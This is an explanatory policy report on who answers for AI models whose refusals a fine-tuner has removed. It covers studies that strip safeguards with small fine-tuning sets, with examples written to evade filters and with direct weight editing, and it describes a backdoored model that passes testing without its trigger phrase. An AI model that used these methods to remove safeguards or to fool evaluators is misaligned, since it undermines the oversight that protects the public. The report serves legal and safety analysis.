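# Who answers for safety after a fine-tuner strips a model's safeguards

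## How a model passes from its developer to others, and what it means to answer for it

Companies that build large AI models train them to decline some requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. Anyone able to train the model further, or to edit it directly, can weaken or remove its refusals and then pass the altered model on. Lawmakers have to decide who must take safety precautions with the altered model, and who must pay if it contributes to harm. China, the European Union and the United States have started to do so in statutes, guidelines and bills, and have chosen different people.

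Suppose a company spends a year building a language model and posts it on Hugging Face, the largest public site for sharing AI models. A programmer who uses a pseudonym downloads it, trains it for an afternoon on a few hundred examples of a chatbot answering every request, and uploads the result under a new name. A small firm in another country wants a chatbot that does not lecture its customers. It finds the programmer's version, builds an app around it without adding a filter, and sells subscriptions. One subscriber asks how to poison a neighbour, gets usable instructions and follows them. Another, in distress, asks how to hurt himself, and the chatbot tells him.

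The company in this example is the original developer. It posted the base model, meaning the model as first released, including its refusals. (Machine-learning researchers often use the same phrase for a model that has not had refusal training.) The programmer is a modifier, someone other than the original developer who changes the model, in this case by fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on a much smaller set of examples. The app firm is a deployer, because it puts the model to use and offers it to others. Statutes often assign duties to a "provider". The EU and China define that word differently, and it could cover the company, the programmer or the firm.

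Hopkins, Cen and colleagues (2025), in *AI Supply Chains*, use the term for the network of models, datasets and organisations behind an AI product. One of their examples is an app that summarises doctors' visits: one organisation trains the language model, the app's maker fine-tunes it, and two unrelated hospitals supply the data. Public sharing makes these chains longer. Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025), in *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, mapped 1.86 million models on Hugging Face. Among others, they traced the 146 descendants of IBM's Granite 3.1, in a family tree five generations deep. Eighteen came directly from IBM's release, and the other 128 all descend from two of those eighteen. *Distinguishing Task-Specific and General-Purpose AI in Regulation* (2025) separates developers, hosting services, adapters who fine-tune and integrators who build applications, but acknowledges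 that the lines between them are often blurry. The maker of the medical app, for example, is both an adapter and an integrator.

### Refusals inside the model, filters outside it

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, which are set by training and determine what text the model produces in response to its input. In the first stage, pretraining, the developer trains the model on a huge quantity of text, mostly scraped from the web. Anderson explains in *Guardrails on Large Language Models, Part 2* that the model can then generate text. At that stage it will continue almost any text, dangerous or not, so the developer trains it again on sample conversations, some of which pair a harmful request with a polite refusal, until its replies resemble the samples. Many developers also have people or another model compare several replies to the same request, then adjust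 the weights to make the preferred kinds of reply more likely. After enough of this training, the model develops refusal behaviour, a tendency to decline most harmful requests, including ones that were not in the samples.

A model's tendency to refuse is stored in the same numbers as its knowledge of grammar and chemistry, not in a written rule, so anyone who can change the numbers can change the tendency. Refusal training also leaves most of the underlying knowledge in place, so the programmer in the example did not have to teach the model anything about poisons. Models acquire most of their core knowledge in pretraining, and developers find it hard to remove afterwards, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026).

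Other safeguards sit outside the weights. A filter is a separate program, often a smaller AI model, that checks requests before they reach the main model, or replies before they reach the user, and blocks those it classes as harmful. Microsoft applies content filters and blocklists by default to nearly all the OpenAI models it hosts. Monitoring works over a longer period. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and can hold back a reply while it runs more checks, or block a single user. If an organisation keeps sending high-risk requests, OpenAI warns it and then cuts it off, usually after seven days.

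Filters and monitoring work only while traffic passes through a computer their operator controls. The original developer could have published a filter alongside its weights, but anyone who holds the weights can run them without it, and Casper and colleagues call such tools trivial to disable. Anderson's series on guardrails covers four points of control: pretraining data, fine-tuning, prompt design and content moderation. Only the first two affect the weights that the programmer downloaded.

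### Downloading the weights, or using a fine-tuning service

The programmer got the model directly, by downloading its weights. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, and can then train it on a home or rented computer without telling anybody.

After that, the original developer mostly sees what other people choose to publish, and even the published derivatives are hard to count. The Chinese company Alibaba told Bloomberg in August 2026 that its open-weight Qwen models had more than 300,000 derivatives (Rai, 2026, *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*). Hugging Face's own report that month, quoted by Constellation Research, put the number on its site at 151,448, with 180 to 210 added each day. Different definitions probably explain much of the gap. In March, Hugging Face (2026) counted 113,000 Qwen derivatives, or over 200,000 if it included every model tagged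 Qwen. None of these figures includes altered copies kept on private machines.

A developer has the most control before release, when it can decide what to leave out of the training data and whether to publish the model at all. After release, it can take down its own page or ask a hosting site to take down someone else's, but existing copies keep working. Casper and colleagues show the difference by comparing two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, a closed model, outside evaluators found it excessively flattering and prone to encouraging self-harm, and OpenAI restored the earlier version. OpenAI cannot do this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with more than three million downloads a month.

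A closed model runs only on the servers of its developer or of a partner, but the developer can still sell fine-tuning. The customer uploads a file of examples, the service trains a private version of the model, and the customer uses that version through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program send requests to another. A policy brief from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, points out that the customer never gets access to the weights. OpenAI's customer guide, *Supervised fine-tuning*, sets a minimum of ten examples per file and suggests starting with fifty.

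The operator of a fine-tuning service can inspect the training file, the finished model and the later traffic, and can step in at each stage. OpenAI tests every tuned model in 13 categories, including illicit instructions, self-harm and violence, and blocks deployment if too many answers in a category fail. Microsoft's *Safety evaluation for fine-tuning (preview)*, which covers GPT-4 and GPT-4o, describes an additional check on the file before training. The service stores only the final verdict on whether the model can be deployed. The screening can be opaque to honest customers. In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Public Moderation API Passed, But Fine-Tuning File Still Rejected*, a customer complained that OpenAI had blocked a training file even though its public moderation tool had flagged nothing in it.

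A closed developer can also retire a customer's fine-tuned model. OpenAI will shut down GPT-4.1 on January 14, 2027, and customers' fine-tuned versions will stop working along with it.

A company that hosts a model still has a limited view of who uses it. If the app firm had built on an OpenAI model, OpenAI would know the firm as a customer but could tell its subscribers apart only if the firm attached an identifier to each request, which OpenAI recommends but does not require. Sometimes the host is not the original developer. AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* lists Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, a closed model, alongside several of Meta's open-weight Llama models. A modifier can therefore fine-tune a Llama model through a hosted service or on their own computers, and how much anyone else can see depends on which they choose.

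OpenAI is phasing out the closed route. It stopped accepting new fine-tuning customers in May 2026. On January 6, 2027, according to its published timetable, it will also stop existing customers from starting new jobs. The route remains available elsewhere. Microsoft (2026) was still expanding fine-tuning of OpenAI's o4-mini in April.

Fine-tuning can remove refusals from both open models and closed models offered with a fine-tuning service. Stanford HAI's *Can Foundation Models Be Safe When Adversaries Can Customize Them?* (2023) concluded that such a closed model carries risks closer to those of an open one. That seems fair about the removal itself, but it is less convincing about what happens afterwards, because the developer of a closed model can switch off the altered version if it discovers the problem.

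### Duty, liability and guilt

People who say that someone should "answer for" an altered model may have any of three things in mind.

A regulatory duty is something the law requires in advance, such as testing a model, documenting it or reporting incidents. A company can breach it without anyone getting hurt, and a public authority usually responds with an order or a fine. Some laws reserve the heaviest duties for the largest models, measuring size by the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used in training. The EU's AI Act has a category for general-purpose AI models, which can competently perform a wide range of tasks, and within it a smaller group with "systemic risk", its term for large-scale risks from the most capable models. Some legal texts also move responsibility to someone who changes a model enough, and call such a change a "substantial modification" or a "substantial alteration".

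Civil liability is the obligation to compensate someone for harm. It arises after the harm, generally because the injured person or their family brings a claim, and much of the argument is about who caused what. Criminal responsibility means punishment by the state, and for serious offences it normally depends on what the accused knew or intended.

In the poisoning case, the three kinds of proceeding could easily involve different parties. The subscriber who poisoned the neighbour is the obvious defendant in a criminal trial. The neighbour needs money for medical care, and the subscriber may have none, so the neighbour's lawyer seeks it from the app firm or the original developer. A regulator might ask whether the original developer tested the model properly before release, and find that it did. The programmer might face all three kinds of proceeding, or none if nobody can identify them.

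Small changes in the facts change this pattern. If the subscriber in distress injures himself, the last person in the chain may have committed no crime, and the dispute is mainly about compensation and whether the app firm owed its users a filter. If nobody had ever used the programmer's version on Hugging Face, there would be no victim and no claim for damages, though somebody might still have breached a duty to test or report.

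### Why the question is hard

One sensible principle is that responsibility should follow ability. The *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) recommends giving each party the risk-management tasks for which it has the information, capability or opportunity to act, or has substantially more of these than others in the chain. This is hard to apply when a fine-tuner strips a model's safeguards, because the information, capability and opportunity are spread across different parties.

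The original developer knows the most about the model because it chose the data, ran the tests and employs people who understand the failures. But it does not know what others later do with the model. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (2026) contrasts this with the position of deployers, who are often smaller and less technically able but adapt the model for the settings where harm occurs. BSA, a trade association for software companies, also says that developers lack this knowledge. Its members have an interest in that conclusion, but the observation is correct for downloaded weights.

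The programmer who removed the safeguards is the hardest party to find. According to Hugging Face, models from individuals, or from scattered groups with no clear geographic base, account for about half of all downloads on the site. Documentation also gets worse further down the chain of derivatives. Laufer and colleagues found that a derivative's model card, the document that describes a model and its risks, is on average about half as long as its parent's, and about 30 per cent of derivatives have cards with wording that marks them as automatically generated. Licences also tend to become more permissive from parent to derivative, sometimes in apparent conflict with the original terms.

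That leaves the app firm. It has a bank account and probably an address, and it is the only business in the chain that deals with the subscribers, but it may understand the model least. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that software suppliers have at times pushed risk management onto their users, and that this works badly when the people responsible lack practical control. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), a proposal for legal infrastructure for AI, similarly argues that recording a downstream company as the owner of a deployed system does not by itself make that company responsible for layers it cannot control.

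Causation is no easier to establish. Hopkins and colleagues compare a fine-tuned model to a blended soup because nobody can cleanly separate what each contributor put in. In the poisoning case, the original developer supplied the chemistry knowledge, the programmer removed the model's refusals, the firm ran no filter, and the subscriber carried out the poisoning. Each can say, with some justification, that the harm also depended on the others.

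Holding only modifiers responsible would also cause problems. *Ensure accountability across the AI lifecycle and value chain*, from the US government's telecommunications agency, NTIA, notes that fine-tuners can reduce the dangers of an upstream model as well as worsen them. A rule that treated every modifier as a suspect would therefore also burden those who make models safer. A law can't rely on deployers alone either, because if the poisoner had downloaded the programmer's version to a laptop and run it at home, there would have been no app firm to sue or regulate. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) treats responsibility for open-weight models that someone has modified for harmful purposes as an open question.

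## What has been shown about fine-tuning that removes refusals

Most of the evidence on fine-tuning and refusals comes from experiments in which researchers give a model a list of harmful requests, fine-tune it, then repeat the requests and count how many it now fulfils. Since 2023, these experiments have mostly shown that fine-tuning easily removes refusals, sometimes unintentionally. They provide much less evidence about how much harm follows.

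### Deliberate removal

Qi, Zeng and colleagues from Stanford, Princeton, Virginia Tech and IBM ran the best-known early experiment, described in *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety* (2023). They used GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed model that OpenAI let its customers fine-tune, and a small version of Llama 2, which Meta had released with open weights.

For the test, the group collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from OpenAI's and Meta's lists of prohibited uses. None of these requests overlapped with the training examples. GPT-4 graded every answer from 1 to 5. The group's "harmfulness rate" is the share of answers that got a 5, so it leaves out answers rated only partly harmful.

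Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten examples of a chatbot complying with harmful requests raised its harmfulness rate from 1.8 to 88.8 per cent and cost less than $0.20. Llama 2's rate rose from 0.3 to 50 per cent with ten examples and to about 80 per cent with fifty, and a hundred examples had no further effect. The altered models also complied with kinds of harmful request that were not in the training examples. Stanford HAI's *Safety Risks from Customizing Foundation Models via Fine-Tuning* (2024), a policy brief by the researchers who ran these tests, takes this as a sign that the fine-tuning exposed bad behaviour that the refusals had been hiding, rather than adding it.

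OpenAI was already screening customers' training files in 2023, but it flagged none of the hundred openly harmful examples that researchers submitted. A stricter filter could have caught them, since GPT-4 gave every one the worst score for harmfulness when the researchers asked it to grade them. The researchers then wrote ten examples with no openly harmful content, which passed every filter they tried, including GPT-4. Fine-tuning on these ten raised GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful responses from 0 to 87.3 per cent.

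The group also produced a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo that looked nearly as safe as the original on the ordinary test, with a harmfulness rate of 4.2 per cent. The rate rose to 63.3 per cent when requests contained a secret phrase. A regulator or hosting company that tested this version without knowing the phrase could easily have passed it.

These figures are out of date. The group told OpenAI about its results before publishing them, and OpenAI now screens finished models as well as training files.

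Later experiments on other models gave similar results. Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) summarise several of them in *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*. Lermen and Rogers-Smith fine-tuned larger versions of Llama 2 and a Mistral model, which then refused only about 1 per cent of unsafe instructions. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's refusals using 340 examples.

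In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025) removed refusals from Llama 3 models of several sizes in two ways, by fine-tuning on 51 harmful examples and by editing the weights directly, without training. The original models typically complied with fewer than 5 per cent of dangerous requests, and the altered ones with up to 95 per cent. Fine-tuning typically lowered the quality of answers to 100 harmless trivia questions by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Direct editing left quality about the same, so a modifier doesn't have to accept a worse model to remove its refusals.

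By 2026, removing a model's refusals no longer took a researcher. In May, the Financial Times and Alice, an AI security company, tested Meta's Llama 3.3 and Google's Gemma 3. Curry (2026) reported in *Researchers Strip AI Guardrails From Google, Meta Models in Minutes* that both models responded to prompts about biological weapons and malware once their safeguards were removed. According to an alert from the law firm Akerman, a Financial Times journalist removed Llama 3.3's safeguards in under ten minutes without specialist hardware. The model then answered questions it had previously refused, including some about lethal doses of biological agents. The altered Gemma 3 gave instructions for spreading chemical agents indoors, wrote code for credit card theft and produced child exploitation content.

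Llama 3.3 was probably one of the easier models to alter. Dombrowski and colleagues had found that, even unaltered, it complied with dangerous requests much more often than others in its family. The more important result is that a journalist could remove its refusals at all. Noam Schwartz, Alice's chief executive, made the same point in NPR's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*, saying that this used to take a senior data scientist and can now be done by anyone with internet access and a $400 laptop. Alice sells safety testing to AI developers, so Schwartz has a commercial reason to stress the danger. But the supply of stripped models has grown as one would expect if Schwartz is right, from about 600 of one common type on Hugging Face in 2024 to over 6,000 in May 2026.

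Removal also remains affordable for much more capable models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) analysed an open-weight model from the Chinese company Zhipu AI for Anthropic. In their simulated tests, attackers using simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64 and 100 per cent of the time. Vonk (2026), in *Open weights, no brakes*, a blog post about the analysis, puts the cost of removing them at about $1,200, which is thousands of times the 2023 price but for a far more capable model. In one test, GLM-5.3 built a complete attack on a known flaw in the Chrome browser in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had considered too dangerous for general release.

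Anthropic competes with Zhipu and keeps its own models closed, so it has an interest in this conclusion. But the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) also found related weaknesses when it assessed the previous version, GLM-5.2, in July 2026. Before anyone had altered the model, its safeguards allowed it to help develop cyberattacks. A fine-tuner has less to remove from such a model, and more of the responsibility arguably belongs to the original developer.

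### Accidental removal

A company can also weaken a model's refusal behaviour by fine-tuning it on entirely harmless data. Qi and colleagues tested this with two public datasets of ordinary instructions and answers, of the kind developers use to make chatbots more helpful. They also fine-tuned Llama 2 on a third dataset, which combines text with images. The harmfulness rate rose every time, though by much less than after fine-tuning meant to remove refusals.

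| Training data in the 2023 study | GPT-3.5 Turbo, before and after | Llama 2, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples designed to evade filters (highest rate reached) | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| First harmless collection | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Second harmless collection | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
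| Harmless text-and-image collection | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

The starting rates differ because the group gave the models different standing instructions in different experiments.

Qi and colleagues offer two possible explanations for why fine-tuning on harmless data can weaken refusals. A model that learns something new may partly overwrite what it learned earlier, including its refusals, or training a model to be helpful may inherently conflict with training it to decline. Refusals concerning malware, fraud, economic harm and political campaigning weakened more than others. Mixing examples of refusals into the harmless data reduced the effect but did not eliminate it.

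Fraser and colleagues illustrate the danger with a chatbot for high-school students. Its maker trusts the original developer's safety work, fine-tunes the model for teaching and takes no further precautions. The chatbot may then produce harmful material that has nothing to do with school. Like the programmer in the poisoning example, its maker has weakened the safeguards, but unintentionally. They think that most well-meaning developers in this position probably do not know it has happened.

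Fraser and colleagues, at the National Research Council Canada, ran their own experiments on newer models, mainly to test how reliable the scores were. They fine-tuned small open-weight models from Meta and Mistral on two harmless collections of 14,624 instructions and answers each, and saved 150 versions of the models along the way. They gave each version 440 unsafe requests covering 44 categories of risk, and another AI model judged whether the answers fulfilled the requests.

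Fine-tuning on the original collections substantially raised compliance in every combination of model and data. The researchers then had the Llama model write its own answers to the same harmless questions and trained it on those, which preserved its refusals much better. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from unfamiliar content or formatting in the training data, rather than from fine-tuning itself.

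The exact scores were less dependable. Fraser and colleagues repeated each training run five times, changing only the random seed, a number that fixes the chance elements of training. In the most extreme case, a Llama model scored 73 per cent for compliance with one seed and 82 per cent with another. A single finished model also responded inconsistently to the same request for abuse aimed at Asian students, once rebuking the user and once writing a xenophobic attack.

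Refusals weakened whichever seed the researchers used, so a spread of nine points doesn't put the main finding in doubt. The spread would matter if a law made someone responsible for any change that measurably reduced a model's safety. Two firms could then fine-tune the same model on the same data and run one test each, and only one of them might measure a reduction. Fraser and colleagues recommend repeated runs for this reason, although these cost more. They also caution that they tested only small models (the largest open one has seven billion weights) and only in English.

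When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini, a closed model, through OpenAI's service on the same harmless collections, it instead complied with fewer unsafe requests than before. They suspect that OpenAI adds safety measures during fine-tuning or when the model answers, but they could not see what these were. Partway through the experiment, OpenAI flagged their account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of ten questions in the safety test, and they dropped those questions from the remaining runs. Accidental loss of safeguards may therefore be avoidable when one company controls the whole process, but a small firm that fine-tunes a downloaded model has to arrange its own precautions.

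### The safety gap

A compliance rate does not show whether the answers are any good. A very small model might agree to explain how to make a dangerous pathogen and then produce nonsense. Dombrowski and colleagues therefore combined a model's willingness with its knowledge. They measured willingness as the share of dangerous requests that the model fulfilled. For knowledge, they used the share of correct answers on a multiple-choice test in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity, whose questions are related to weapons and attacks but generally harmless in themselves. They multiplied the two to estimate what they call effective dangerous capability. The safety gap is the difference between a stripped copy and the original:

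safety gap = (accuracy × compliance after removal) − (accuracy × compliance before removal)

Removing the refusals barely changed accuracy, so the gap depends heavily on how accurate the model already was. In biology, accuracy rose from about 55 per cent for a Llama 3 model with one billion weights to about 85 per cent for one with 405 billion. If both models complied with 5 per cent of dangerous requests before removal and 95 per cent afterwards, the gap would be 0.55 × 0.90, or about 0.50, for the small model and 0.85 × 0.90, or about 0.77, for the large one. Real compliance rates varied between models, but the measured gap also widened with size in both Llama 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family.

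With their safeguards in place, most of the Llama 3 models scored below 0.05 whatever their size. A developer that tested only the safeguarded versions would see little difference between them, although their stripped copies differ a great deal. In 2025 Dombrowski and colleagues found no public sign that Meta, Alibaba or DeepSeek had tested their models with the safeguards removed. This matters for how a law should word a duty to test, because an original developer could report honest and reassuring results from which a regulator would learn almost nothing about the version a modifier will produce an hour after release.

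The measure is rough. Each question has four answer choices, so a model that knew nothing and complied with everything would score about 0.25 by guessing. Dombrowski and colleagues acknowledge that their figure may overstate the danger if models are worse at answering dangerous questions than harmless ones. They studied only two model families, and neither had safeguards designed to withstand fine-tuning.

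A more knowledgeable model can be more dangerous without its refusals, and open-weight models have been catching up with closed ones. The UK's AI Security Institute found that GLM-5.2 trailed the best closed models on cyber tasks by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The University of Waterloo's *Major security weaknesses found in leading open AI models* describes a 2026 study of how a range of open-weight models respond to tampering. The study's lead, Rambhatla, warned that the consequences of removing safety features grow as models become more powerful, but added that the weaknesses may not be unique to open models.

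### When the safeguard is the defect

Perplexity, an American AI company, objected to some of the refusals in DeepSeek-R1, an open-weight reasoning model from China. The model either refused questions on politically sensitive subjects or answered them in line with pro-Chinese positions. In a blog post quoted by eWeek, Perplexity's team wrote that it could not use R1's reasoning abilities "without first mitigating its bias and censorship".

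Perplexity responded by retraining the model and releasing the result in February 2025 as R1 1776. The retraining involved roughly 300 censored topics and 40,000 user prompts, according to the model's entry, *R1 1776*, in the online AI product catalogue There's An AI For That. Perplexity's model card, *R1 1776*, describes a test with more than 1,000 examples in several languages, in which human reviewers and AI judges assessed how often the model still evaded a question or gave a sanitised answer. Perplexity offered the model through its own service and also published the weights, which made it both a modifier and a deployer.

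Perplexity took another company's open-weight model and trained it to answer questions that it had previously declined, which is technically similar to what the programmer in the poisoning example did. The Decoder's *Perplexity AI removes Chinese censorship from Deepseek R1* treated the handling of censored topics as the original model's main limitation. Few readers in Europe or America would call the retraining an attack on safety, but a Chinese official might well do so. Counting lost refusals cannot settle that disagreement, so a law that penalises the removal of safeguards has to specify which ones it means. Given what Fraser and colleagues found about harmless data, it would also be sensible to check whether this kind of retraining unintentionally weakens refusals on unrelated subjects, such as weapons.

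People also have reasons to remove refusals about dangerous subjects. Schwartz told NPR that unrestricted models help with cybersecurity research and catching criminals, and a counterterrorism researcher said police might use one to simulate an attack. The developer of one removal tool objected more broadly to a handful of companies deciding what is acceptable. That objection seems stronger for political questions than for nerve agents, but the same tool removes refusals on both.

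### From compliance to harm

A model can comply with a harmful request without hurting anyone. In an example from Fraser and colleagues, a fine-tuned Llama model was asked for political insults to use at a family dinner. It replied with a bland remark about the economy, and the automatic judge recorded this as compliance. Across hate-speech requests, further training made this model comply more often but changed the average toxicity of its answers much less. The Mistral model's answers did become more toxic.

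For more serious requests, harm follows only if the answer is correct and somebody acts on it. The added risk also depends on whether that person could have got the same help elsewhere. The Combating Terrorism Center's *Guardrails Under Test*, a July 2026 commentary, reports on a pilot test in which almost a third of AI models' responses gave meaningful help with preparing terrorist activity, even with guardrails in place. Someone who could have got such an answer from an ordinary chatbot gains mainly privacy from using a stripped one. The commentary still regards guardrail removal as the most worrying problem strategically, because guardrails can probably be removed from all open-weight models and nobody can recall the weights after release.

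The best-documented misuse of stripped models is a propaganda operation. Recorded Future's *CopyCop Deepens Its Playbook with New Websites and Targets*, a 2025 report from a threat-intelligence company, describes a covert Russian network that had set up more than 300 websites that year, many posing as local news outlets. The company found two uncensored versions of a small Llama 3 model that the network was "likely" using to generate articles on its own servers. One article still ended with a chatbot's note saying the rewrite was meant to be clear and concise. The OECD's *AI-Powered Russian Disinformation Network Expands with Hundreds of Fake News Sites* (2025), an AI-generated entry in an incident database, presents the use of Llama 3 as fact, but it relies on a press article and adds no new evidence.

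The evidence that the network published AI-written articles is strong, and the link to those two models is probable. It is much less clear that removing the refusals made a difference, because many safeguarded models would probably also rewrite a news story with a slant. Recorded Future emphasises that the network avoided relying on Western AI providers by hosting its own models, but it could have done the same with an unaltered open-weight model.

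The harm is also hard to attribute to the machine-written articles. Of 35 new sites aimed at American readers, 29 had so far only republished rewritten news. The content that regularly drew an audience was targeted material that people behind the network had probably prepared, such as deepfakes and fake interviews with whistleblowers.

Other evidence is weaker. NPR cites a member of a pro-ISIS chat room who claimed to have used an "uncensored" AI to research explosives for an attack on a building in the United States. On a cybercrime forum, a user who wanted an AI model to make scam calls got a recommendation for a tool that removes refusals. Both are people's own accounts of what they had done or wanted to do, and neither describes a completed crime.

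Stronger models have not yet produced clearer cases. Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, observed that by October 6, 2026, more than a month after Zhipu released GLM-5.3's weights, nobody had publicly attributed a serious attack to the model (Blanco, 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Lambert thinks this weakens the case for banning open models. The lack of reported attacks is some evidence against the most alarming predictions, but a month is a short time, and Zhipu has no logs of what people do with the model on their own computers.

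## The EU's test for when a fine-tuner becomes responsible for the model

The EU's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, assigns its duties for general-purpose AI models to the "provider", meaning whoever develops such a model, or has it developed, and places it on the EU market under their own name or trademark. Every provider must have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data. Most must also keep technical documentation and share information with companies that build on the model. Providers of models with systemic risk must test them, assess and reduce the risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The European Commission enforces these duties and, since August 2, 2026, has been able to fine a provider up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

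A modifier who counts as a provider takes on some of these duties, but the Act has no article defining when a modifier becomes a provider. The law firm Freshfields contrasts this gap with the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Under Article 25, anyone who makes a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system becomes its provider.

For general-purpose models, the EU law addresses modification only in two recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that come before its articles. Courts use recitals to interpret the articles, but a recital alone cannot create a duty. Recital 97 mentions that people may modify or fine-tune models "into new models" but does not specify how much change that takes. Recital 109 limits a provider's obligations after a modification to the modification itself, for example to adding the changes and the new training data to the existing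 documentation.

It is unclear whose obligations Recital 109 limits. In *The regulation of fine-tuning*, Hacker and Holweg consider whether it covers only original developers that update their own models, or anyone who fine-tunes a model. They prefer the wider reading, partly because an original developer often doesn't know that someone has fine-tuned its model. They add that, on the narrow reading, if an organisation trained a systemic-risk model on hate speech from the internet forum 4chan, nobody would have to assess the resulting hate bot. They accept that only the Court of Justice of the EU can settle the question.

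### The steps of the test

The European Commission adopted the wider reading in July 2025 in its *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models*. The guidelines do not bind companies or courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them. Under them, the programmer in the poisoning example would become a provider only if several conditions were met.

The original model must be general-purpose. The Commission's indicator is that the model was trained with more than 10²³ floating-point operations (FLOP) and can generate language or turn text into images or video. Developers typically use about that much compute to train a model with one billion weights on a large amount of data, so most well-known open-weight chatbots qualify.

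The fine-tuner also has to be independent of the original developer. When a developer fine-tunes its own model, or has someone do so on its behalf, the Commission treats the result as the same model, however much computing the work took. Fine-tuning through a hosted service is harder to classify. The Commission would assess each case and may consider who controls the model's weights. Customers who fine-tune through OpenAI's service never hold the weights, so OpenAI might count as the party that made the change.

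A modifier counts as a provider only after making a "significant change" to how general the model is, what it can do or how much systemic risk it poses. The Commission compares this test to one in the Blue Guide, its handbook on EU product rules, under which a product may count as new if it is overhauled to change its original performance, purpose or type.

The Commission uses the amount of compute spent on a modification as an indicator of whether the change is significant. The threshold is one third of the compute used to train the original model. If the modifier cannot be expected to know that figure and cannot estimate it, the threshold is instead one third of 10²⁵ FLOP when the original model has systemic risk, and one third of 10²³ FLOP when it does not.

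The Commission expects that anyone who uses this much computing will have changed the model noticeably and trained it on a lot of new data, which makes documentation and a copyright policy worthwhile. For systemic-risk models, it adds that the original developer could not reasonably have foreseen the resulting change in risk. It set the threshold as a proportion because processing the same training data takes more computing on a larger model.

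Finally, the modifier has to place the model on the EU market. Uploading it to a public repository such as Hugging Face is enough, even if the modifier is outside the EU and charges nothing. But the Act's definition also requires supply "in the course of a commercial activity". A hobbyist who shares a stripped model for fun might therefore escape the rules, however large the change.

### What the modifier would owe

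As a provider, the programmer would have few duties. Following Recital 109, the Commission limits the documentation to the modification, and the copyright policy and data summary to the new training data. If the programmer releases the model under a free and open-source licence and earns nothing from it, the documentation duties do not apply unless the model has systemic risk. The programmer would then need only a copyright policy and a public summary of a few hundred training examples. The programmer would not have to test the altered model, warn anyone or restore its refusals.

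A modifier who becomes the provider of a systemic-risk model has many more duties. The Commission presumes that the altered model also has systemic risk, so the modifier must notify the Commission within two weeks and take on the safety duties, including evaluation and risk reduction. These duties probably apply to the whole altered model. The guidelines mention Recital 109's limit only for the documentation, copyright and data-summary duties, and an earlier draft had ruled out such a limit for systemic-risk models, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* (2025).

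The one-third rule can therefore put safety duties on a modifier only when the model has systemic risk. For less capable models, it mostly determines who must prepare the documentation.

### From the April 2025 draft to the current rule

The Commission's AI Office, which is responsible for this part of the Act, proposed a much lower threshold in its April 2025 public consultation. It planned to presume that a model was general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10²² FLOP, and that a modifier became a provider after using a third of that, about 3.3 × 10²¹ FLOP, whatever the size of the original model. For models that already had systemic risk, the threshold was about 3.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

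The draft also covered models just below the systemic-risk level. If the original training and the modification together exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP, the modifier would become the provider of a systemic-risk model. Hacker and Holweg approved because this would have stopped companies from avoiding the heavier duties by splitting the work among several firms. The rules for modifiers in the final guidelines do not include this provision.

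In July 2025, the Commission raised the threshold for general-purpose models tenfold. It explained that the smaller models it had used as reference points came from academic groups and non-profits and were unrepresentative. It also replaced the fixed threshold for modifiers with a proportion of the original model's compute.

Accounts of the draft differ. Hacker and Holweg describe it as already setting the threshold at a third of the original model's compute, as does *EU Commission* (2025), a comparison of the two versions by the law firm Orrick. The account from artificialintelligenceact.eu appeared three days after the draft and includes calculations of the resulting figures, so it is probably more reliable.

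The rule appears not to have changed in 2026. The download page for the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) is dated July 18, 2025 and lists no later version. Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates the guidelines to April 2026 in one place and July 2026 in another, but it describes the same 10²³ threshold, so these dates look like mistakes. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the AI Act that took effect in July 2026, mainly postponed the rules for high-risk systems. None of the changes Mayer Brown lists affects the one-third rule.

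In June 2026 the AI Office was still preparing guidelines on when a change to a high-risk system counts as a substantial modification, according to Schnurr's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026). The Commission can amend or withdraw the 2025 guidelines if technology or experience warrants it.

### A worked example

The guidelines include a rule of thumb for the computing that it takes to train a typical large language model:

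training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Parameters are the model's weights. Tokens are the pieces of text a model processes, often short words or parts of longer ones.

Training an open-weight model with 70 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens takes about 6 × (70 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is below 10²⁵ FLOP, so the Act does not presume that the model has systemic risk. Someone who modifies the model using more than a third of the original training compute, or 2.1 × 10²⁴ FLOP, will normally count as a provider.

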